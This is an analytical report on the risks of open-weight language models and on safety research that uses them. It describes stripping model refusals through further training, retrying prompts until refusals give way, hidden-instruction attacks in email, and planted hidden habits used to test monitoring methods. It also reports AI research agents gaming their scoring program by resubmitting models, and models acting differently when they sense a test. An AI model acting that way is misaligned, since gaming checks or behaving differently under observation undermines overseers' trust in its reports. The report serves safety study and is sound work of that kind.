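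The record for language models is thinner, and many of the models in it are closed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have found evidence that members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan violence. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it also offers a free chatbot. If the members used only the chatbot, they didn't need the weights, and the case would be weak evidence about the danger of releasing them.

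Other cases are hard to classify. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, describes criminals who built an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Some of those may be open-weight models on badly protected servers, while others may be closed models reached through the victim's account. Either way, criminals who use a victim's computers don't pay for them. This weakens one reassurance from Tse and colleagues, who expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups because running them is expensive.

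### Have closed models caused more harm?

Some supporters of open models think the record already supports their view. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) recommends Florian Brand's June 2026 essay *The Myth of unsafe Open Source AI*. By Lambert's summary, Brand argues that people regularly get past the guardrails of closed models and cause real harm, while the risks of open-weight models are still hypothetical.

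Brand is right that closed models are not a safe baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models. If criminals can get what they want from a closed model, an open one adds less risk. Image models, though, have already caused harm.

Incident counts are of little use for comparing the risks of open and closed language models unless we also know how much people use each kind. Suppose closed models accounted for 90% of all use and 80% of recorded misuse. They would be involved in four times as many incidents as open models, but open models would be more than twice as risky per use. The real shares are unknown. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights in August 2026. But OpenRouter's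 data don't cover people who go straight to ChatGPT or Claude, or those who run a model on their own computer.

Detection is a bigger problem for the argument. Anthropic knew about the attacks on thirty organisations because the hackers were using its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the victims might have discovered the attacks without learning which model was involved. Similarly, Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible for its break-in when it reported it on 16 July 2026. It found out five days later because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal using a downloaded model would not have done.

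Attackers also tend to prefer the most capable tools, and until recently those were all closed. The record up to mid-2026 is therefore a poor guide to what people will do with models like K3. A fairer comparison would count only cases in which investigators recovered the attackers' own software, because they can then identify the model no matter who was running it. Until someone makes that comparison, the few known incidents with open language models are mild evidence that these models have not yet caused disaster and almost no evidence that they are safer than closed ones.

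### What this means for a hybrid institution

All the open-weight models in these hacking tests came from Z.AI, DeepSeek or Moonshot. None is fully open, and none came from a hybrid institution. Marin's Snowball trails even the open-weight models of its size and is further behind the much larger K3, so someone looking for help with a cyberattack has no reason to choose it. Amodei welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities, from mandatory tests.

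General lag figures can mislead for specialised models, because a hybrid can be near the front of a narrow field, as MarinDNA seems to be, while its language models are well behind. MarinDNA's larger rival, Evo 2, is also public, which limits the risk MarinDNA adds, but a biology model still needs its own assessment. Kapoor and colleagues' test also mainly covers weights. A hybrid that publishes its data, code and failed experiments helps other people train models, and nobody has measured how much that adds to the risk.

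If a hybrid released the best open-weight model, every later developer could cite that model to show that its own release added little risk.

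## Experiments on the safeguards of open models

Government testers measured the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as the developers had built them. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further and change how it behaves. Some researchers therefore now try to remove a model's safeguards, as an attacker would, and compare the result with the original or with other models.

A developer can build a safeguard into a model's weights in two main ways. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Companies also run separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, but people running a model on their own machines can switch these off.

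### Refusals are easy to remove

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Some were malicious, while others imitated a business that adapts a model using harmless data and accidentally weakens its safeguards. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one, as a determined attacker would. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing.

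The team counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this condition, some models agreed to everything but had lost so much ability that they would have been little use to a criminal. Even with this condition, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

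Earlier, developers of such defences often reported that they held for thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of text. When other people attacked these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make undoing them more laborious.

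Closed models have a similar weakness if the company lets customers train them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of both Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training them further, and argues that restricting weights therefore misses the main problem. But a company can still screen its customers' training data and shut down a misused model.

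### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

Training a model to refuse doesn't remove its dangerous knowledge, which further training can make accessible again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the material.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a short phase with more scientific text and worked questions. One model trained on unfiltered data as a control. For the others, the researchers checked every document against a list of 6,178 scientific terms linked to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check.

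The stronger filter removed everything that failed this check. The weaker filter did the same in the main phase, but in the last phase it passed suspicious documents to a small language model, which kept those that looked harmless. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models had the same amount of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even with the version that used the most.

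The team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology closely related to dangerous biology. They did not test whether anyone could make a weapon. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also used a harder format in which the model judged each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

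| Model | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, harder format | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

In the harder format, filtering lowered the score to about the level of guessing. It did little harm to general ability. The stronger filter lowered the general average by half a point, while the weaker one raised it by almost two. Nearly all of that rise came from a single reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves models. The averages could also hide losses that matter to particular groups of users. A vaccine researcher, for example, might find that a filtered model answers questions about viruses too poorly to be useful.

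The team then tried to teach the models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text also quickly broke the post-training defences, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This helps a hospital or business that wants to adapt an open model without accidentally making it dangerous.

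The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also say that filtering works about ten times better than later defences. Both figures seem to come from this one experiment, so they don't confirm it independently.

### When someone supplies the missing facts

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding a post-training defence to a filtered model reduced this ability, but no defence the team tried withstood further training combined with text supplied in the prompt.

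The team replies that someone who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires understanding and combining many papers, because a capable model could help a lot with that even if all the papers were public. The models in this experiment were too weak to show how much.

The same limit could be useful to a company with a closed model. The company could train the model without the dangerous facts, keep them in a separate database, and give only vetted users access to that database.

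The team also tried to improve on filtering by training models on false information about biological threats. This training didn't help much and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The team suspects that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### What filtering can't do, or may not do

Filtering training data seems to work for keeping a model from learning detailed knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. It works much less well for preventing general behaviour, such as producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to trick. A model needs very little specialised knowledge to be abusive, and examples of abuse may help it learn what to avoid.

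Hacking may be a harder case than biology, because people need much the same knowledge to attack software and to repair it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. If they do, the results for a model with 6.9 billion parameters may overstate how well the same filtering would work on larger ones.

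OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss-120b is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several other biology collections. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without these reductions in biology text. The two models did about equally well on biology.

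This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a lot from half a collection. OpenAI's experiment is also weaker, since its two models may have differed in many other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data. OpenAI has not published enough about its filtering for outsiders to work out why it had so little effect.

Biological foundation models, which learn from data such as DNA sequences, may need different safeguards from language models. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in such a model after filtering and that common techniques can recover it. So a hybrid institution that builds DNA models, as Open Athena does with MarinDNA, can't assume that safeguards tested on language models will work on them. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance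 in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes a similar point about removing information from open-weight models in general.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss further, as this attacker might, using OpenAI's own best methods.

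The researchers first trained a version of the model that almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. They compared these with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

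In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It outscored human experts on a set of long written questions but was worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search.

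Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as stopping too soon or wasting time on slow commands. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the attacks on simulated networks.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results affected the decision to release. The company's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It judged that the marginal risk was small and released the weights.

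That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence, although OpenAI was judging its own model against its own thresholds. Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with other open models that had not been given the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much it added to what people could already download. This error would have made OpenAI more cautious about releasing gpt-oss.

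The comparison with o3 was reassuring only because OpenAI considered o3 itself fairly safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first time a model had reached that level. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A new open-weight model could be much weaker than Astra and still be dangerous, so developers can no longer use the best closed model as a safe upper limit.

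### Tests of newer models in 2026

In July 2026, Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models using the same approach as OpenAI. Tse and colleagues now say that worst-case tests of this kind are necessary before any open-weight release, and that auditors need full access to the weights to do them properly.

Some of that team work at Z.AI. The company reported no results from safeguard benchmarks when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, five months before the framework, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

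CAISI tested those safeguards itself. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the test, though less often than the other Chinese models.

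These results help explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests. The model seems to react more to stated bad intentions than to dangerous work, and criminals don't have to state their intentions.

Other open models also had weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

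None of these government tests measures the worst case. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and says its results measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it probably slightly underestimated their performance.

UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. K3 averaged 17 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Testing before release is sensible, but the published results don't include a version of K3 with further training, so they don't cover misuse by people who train the released weights further.

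CAISI also tested a safeguard that openness threatens much less, an AI agent's resistance to instructions that an attacker has hidden in the email it reads. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack of this kind, but it was easier to hijack than the American closed models when CAISI used software to search for new attacks. The person running the model has no reason to remove this safeguard, because it protects them, although further training might still weaken it by accident.

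### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that a safeguard withstood particular methods and a certain amount of effort, and the effort in these experiments varied enormously. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips. Even at $4 per chip-hour, twice the rate the Olmo team paid for older chips, that would cost about $136. OpenAI assumed a budget over seven thousand times as large, for a much bigger model. The filtered models may therefore be well protected against a hobbyist, but the experiment provides little evidence about how well they would withstand attacks by a government.

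O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run a hundred steps of further training can probably run thousands more at little extra cost, but they expect good training data to be harder to get. Building WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and making truly dangerous data might require rarer expertise. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. If one group made and shared such a dataset, later attackers would avoid most of the cost.

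Attackers also have more time than the developer, who tests a model for a few weeks before release. People who download the model can try new methods on the same weights for years, and can combine it with better tools or with other models that did not exist when the developer tested it. The Singapore Consensus says that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

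These experiments also can't measure harm in the real world. Someone who gets good answers about biology still needs materials, laboratory skill and a reason to hurt people. Even a perfect test of the model wouldn't measure any of these.

### Who can run these experiments

Anyone with a few good chips can download an open-weight model and test whether its refusals survive further training. Testing a pretraining filter is much harder, because researchers have to control the data and train at least two models from scratch, one with the filter and one without.

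Each full training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100s. One run would take more than five months on four H100s, four being the number of GPUs used by the median paper in Hao and colleagues' study. The team's contract for all its pretraining cost $476,000. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long run and then have to start again.

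Large companies could easily afford such experiments. Several have said that they filter harmful material from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the results. Other developers therefore can't learn much from them. UK AISI and EleutherAI published their models and code, including the versions that didn't work, so other researchers can examine what filtering changes inside a model without paying to train one.

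The next step is to test whether filtering still works in larger and more capable models, and a hybrid institution is well placed to do this. The largest Olmicro model took about 21,500 chip-hours to pretrain, not much more than one *Deep Ignorance* run, so Ai2 could probably afford to train a second version on filtered data. Pretraining a matched pair the size of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $4 million at the rate the Olmo team used, a large share of a hybrid's yearly budget. It would be cheaper to train pairs of small models at several sizes and see whether the benefit of filtering shrinks as model size increases, much as Marin uses small runs to forecast large ones.

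A fully open laboratory would also have to decide how much to publish about the data it filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed as a precaution, even though the material was fairly harmless. If a laboratory filtered out dangerous text, a complete public record of its data would show people where to find it.

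## What safety research has gained from open models

Open access to a model lets people study how it goes wrong, though it also lets them strip its safeguards. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 meeting organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, reports that many researchers, policymakers and companies have started to see openness as good for safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists easier safety research as a benefit of open-weight models. It is harder to say how much safety has gained, because researchers might have done the same work through a closed service, and what they learn from small models may not apply to the large ones that cause most of the worry.

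### Which models researchers use

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed well-cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention a leading open-weight model and found 242 that needed its weights. About two-thirds trained the model further, and 27% examined its internal workings. In 135 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and study the replies. The comparison shows what researchers do with weights, but not how common each kind of work is, because the team left out papers that only prompted an open model.

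Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, searched 74,029 papers on language processing. Of those published since 2023, 54% used at least one open-weight model and 48% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Meta's open models appeared in 15,126 papers and Alibaba's in 8,788. The median open model had 8 billion parameters.

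Downloads give a different ranking. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, about twice as many as for Meta's Llama. Qwen was also the base for 69% of the adapted models published that February. The paper count goes back to years when Llama led, which probably explains most of the difference. None of these counts separates safety papers from the rest, so they can't show what share of safety research depends on open models.

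Dong and colleagues also found that, of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from the three big companies, about a third relied on at least one version that the company had since shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies was gone. Nobody outside the company can rerun those experiments, and only 14% of mentions gave the exact version. Later researchers may therefore be unable to check a safety result about a closed model, such as a finding that the model deceives its users, a problem that downloaded models avoid.

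### Reading a model's internal states

A language model's layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Some researchers try to read these to find faults that don't show in the model's answers. They usually test a reading method by training a model to have a hidden behavior and checking whether the method finds it. They need the model's weights for this, because closed services give outsiders little or no access to activations.

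Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked whether such tests are realistic. They built 61 models from the versions of Olmo 2 and Google's Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters. Each model had one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They instilled the habits using several training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a reading method might have done better on one model simply because that model's habit was stronger.

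The team then tried four ways of reading activations. One used a second language model trained to describe activations in words. Another amplified the difference between the altered model and the original to see which topics would appear in its output. The other two translated activations directly into likely words.

Success in finding the habit depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. Researchers usually add it at the end, with a short round of extra training. It was often harder to find when the team instead worked it into Olmo's original preference-tuning data, which is closer to how a real fault would arise. Habits learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder to find.

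Earlier successes with these methods therefore probably overstate how well they would detect a real hidden fault. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reaches a similar conclusion from behavioural evidence, arguing that several published collections of such test models act unnaturally. These results are discouraging but useful, because a developer who relied on the methods without knowing this could miss something dangerous. To build the most realistic test, the team needed Olmo's post-training data as well as its weights. Ai2 had published that data, but Google has not published the equivalent for Gemma.

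Activations can also help explain why a model behaves differently when it seems to know it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this awareness in open models and found that their results barely agreed. When the researchers pushed the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model in a direction linked to this awareness, the model mentioned being tested two to three times as often. This showed that the internal state helps cause what the model says, which the researchers could not have learned from its answers alone.

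### Tracing a fault to its training data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, is a good example of work that needs a fully open model. They noticed that Olmo 2 7B became less safe partway through post-training. After learning from worked examples, it refused harmful requests. After preference tuning, it often agreed to them if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Nobody had planted this fault. To find its source, they did the following:

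1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered.
2. For each request, they fed both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The average of these differences gave them a direction that represented the fault.
3. They did the same for all 378,000 pairs in the preference-tuning data, subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one.
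4. They ranked the pairs by how closely their direction matched that of the fault.
5. They removed the 30,000 closest matches and repeated the preference tuning.

The retrained model gave 63% fewer harmful answers to a separate set of 120 requests, and did no worse on tests of mathematics and following instructions. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused, so the labels seemed to be reversed. Swapping the labels cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out those from the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84%.

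The retraining makes this strong evidence, because finding suspicious examples alone wouldn't have shown whether they caused the fault. Once built, the ranking tool cost about $30 in computing to run, compared with about $320 and $500 for the two alternatives. An attacker could use the same direction to make the earlier checkpoint comply with harmful requests, but there are already easier ways to remove refusals.

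The success may not extend to other behaviours. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to trace seven traits of Olmo 3 7B to its training data, including its use of bold type, its liberal lean and its habit of telling people that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most traits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples called someone's feelings or concerns valid, yet removing the top-scoring 10% didn't make the model say so less often. Refusal, the behaviour Goodfire studied, was the one clear exception.

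To check that their methods could work, Rosser and Lee mixed harmful financial advice into harmless data. The best method found 97% of the bad documents, and removing the documents it flagged eliminated the resulting misbehaviour. They suspect that Olmo had already learned to act like a typical chatbot in an earlier stage of training, so almost any later examples would bring out all of those habits. Training on programming problems alone brought out most of them. When they repeated part of the experiment on a checkpoint from before that earlier stage, removing examples worked somewhat better. Their training imitated Ai2's on a smaller scale, using 1% of the data and changing only a small add-on to the weights, so the full process might give different results.

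### Following safety through training

Testing only a finished model gives little idea of when in training it became safe or unsafe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. On SORRY-Bench, a safety test, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The Instruct version's rate fell to 3.0% after training on worked examples, rose after preference tuning, and ended at 3.9%. On a second test, AILuminate, its rate rose from 4.8% after the worked examples to 9.8% in the finished model.

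Someone who saw only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that post-training had worked well and miss that an intermediate checkpoint was safer on both tests. That checkpoint was not necessarily a better model, since a model that refused everything would give no unsafe answers. According to Goodfire, preference tuning also made Olmo 2 less safe. Mislabelled preference pairs might be part of the cause in both models, and anyone can check because the data are public.

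Think, the reasoning version, ended with a higher rate of unsafe answers than Instruct, at 7.6% on SORRY-Bench. But Ai2 trained the two on different data, so the difference doesn't show that reasoning makes a model less safe. Testing that would require training two versions that differ only in the reasoning.

### AI agents that repair small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery, social bias and giving in to tricks that bypass a model's refusals. For each failure, they tried to repair an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma or Olmo family.

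Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one H200 chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring on three to five tests. The agents shared their results and built on each other's code. They could not use answers from a stronger model as training data, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

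share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore score 0.5. The program combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test fails to improve, so an agent could not win by doing well on only one test.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The researchers compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods beat the human ideas on all seven failures that the people worked on. On three of the seven, no human idea improved safety without harming general abilities.

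The comparison favored the agents. The people submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of their lead will be luck. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a better score, but none of the reported methods came from cheating.

Open models made this project cheap, and because its code and tests are also public, others can repeat most of it. The project needed only model weights, and Anthropic could presumably have used small models of its own. To repeat it exactly, outsiders also need Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic may one day retire.

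### Do the results carry over to larger models?

Chen and colleagues reran their methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held. Goodfire found that the fault it had studied was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studied probes, simple classifiers that detect information in a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. With a million labelled examples, the error was 0.111 on the base version of Olmo 3 7B and 0.072 on the 32B version. The error also fell during pretraining. Some tools for monitoring models may therefore work better on larger ones.

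These findings may not hold for much larger models. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as the largest model that Chen's agents repaired in their main experiment. In Szablewski's study, the results changed even between two models of about the same size, so there is little reason to trust a ranking of methods from a model with a billion parameters. Some failures may not exist in small models. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, and each attempt to study those would take much longer than half an hour.

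Anthropic was able to try the approach on a much stronger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on it, and the best brought the checkpoint's safety score to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is encouraging for the general procedure, but it doesn't show that a repair found on a small open model would work on Opus, because Sonnet searched for new training data for that checkpoint.

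Safety work on small models can also be useful when it doesn't carry over to larger ones, because so many people run small models. Models with under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, though automated systems inflate that figure.

### Could closed companies offer the same access?

A company could let vetted researchers work on its models under supervision. For the studies above, it would have to share the following.

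| Study | What the researchers used | What a closed company would have to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Weights | Custom training, with full control over the method |
| *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* | Weights | A way to read and change activations |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | Checkpoints | Prompt access to unfinished models |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Weights and post-training data | Activations, and preference tuning on altered data |
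| Goodfire | Checkpoints and post-training data | Activations, the data itself, and repeated retraining |

All of this is technically possible. The checkpoint study would be fairly easy to support, because the researchers only had to ask each version questions. Miller and colleagues think companies keep access narrow to protect their intellectual property, competitive position and revenue. Current services for training closed models also reveal little about how the training works, which limits what scientists can conclude from it.

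Supervised access would let researchers study the most capable models, which is a large advantage. But the company would choose who got in and could end the access. Rosser and Lee didn't need permission from Ai2 or Goodfire to try variants of Goodfire's method on a newer model and publish a result that limits what people should expect from the method. A company would have less reason to admit someone who wanted to show that its safety methods don't work.

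Some safety research depends on private data and would gain little from an open release. To test whether public conversations reveal the same faults as real use of its products, OpenAI had five of its models write new replies in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with estimates from its own traffic, based on at least about 200,000 conversations per model. A hybrid institution without a popular chatbot couldn't make this comparison, even if its models were fully open.

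Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists many other studies by company researchers, including a 2025 pilot alignment evaluation with OpenAI. It would be hard to count how many needed open models, because one project can use both open and closed models, as Chen's did. Companies also publish tools that help outsiders, such as Anthropic's Petri, a program in which AI agents question another model to look for bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues used Petri to check their repaired open models.

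Open models have most clearly helped researchers trace faults to their causes and independently check other people's methods. Much of that work needs training data and checkpoints as well as weights. Some safety research does not need open models.

### What a larger fully open model would allow

With a fully open model close to the frontier, researchers could look for when in training it starts to recognise tests, then change the data and see whether it still learns to do so. They can already try this with Olmo 3, but a model that can plan over long tasks might learn this differently. They could also add a hidden habit during a capable model's original training and test whether today's reading methods detect it. Szablewski's results make this one of the more urgent experiments, since companies may come to rely on such methods for models much larger than those tested.

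Another gap is research on faults that arise during long tasks. Suppose a model spends hours writing software and then hides a mistake. Researchers could examine its activations at that moment using only the weights. If they also had the training record, they could check whether the model had been rewarded for hiding mistakes, remove those rewards, and train it again. This would require a model that can finish such tasks, and most fully open models so far cannot. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model may be a candidate once its post-training is complete.

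Retraining would be the main obstacle to doing this research on much larger models. Goodfire was able to repeat preference tuning many times on a model with 7 billion parameters, but few universities could do the same on one with hundreds of billions. Dong and colleagues measured how unevenly the use of different kinds of model is spread across institutions, on a scale from 0 (all institutions use them equally) to 1 (one institution accounts for all use). For 2026, open models with more than 70 billion parameters scored 0.90, compared with about 0.82 for those with 10 billion or fewer. A hybrid that released a near-frontier model would probably also have to lend outsiders chips or run their experiments for them, but Ai2's new cluster is mainly for its own team.
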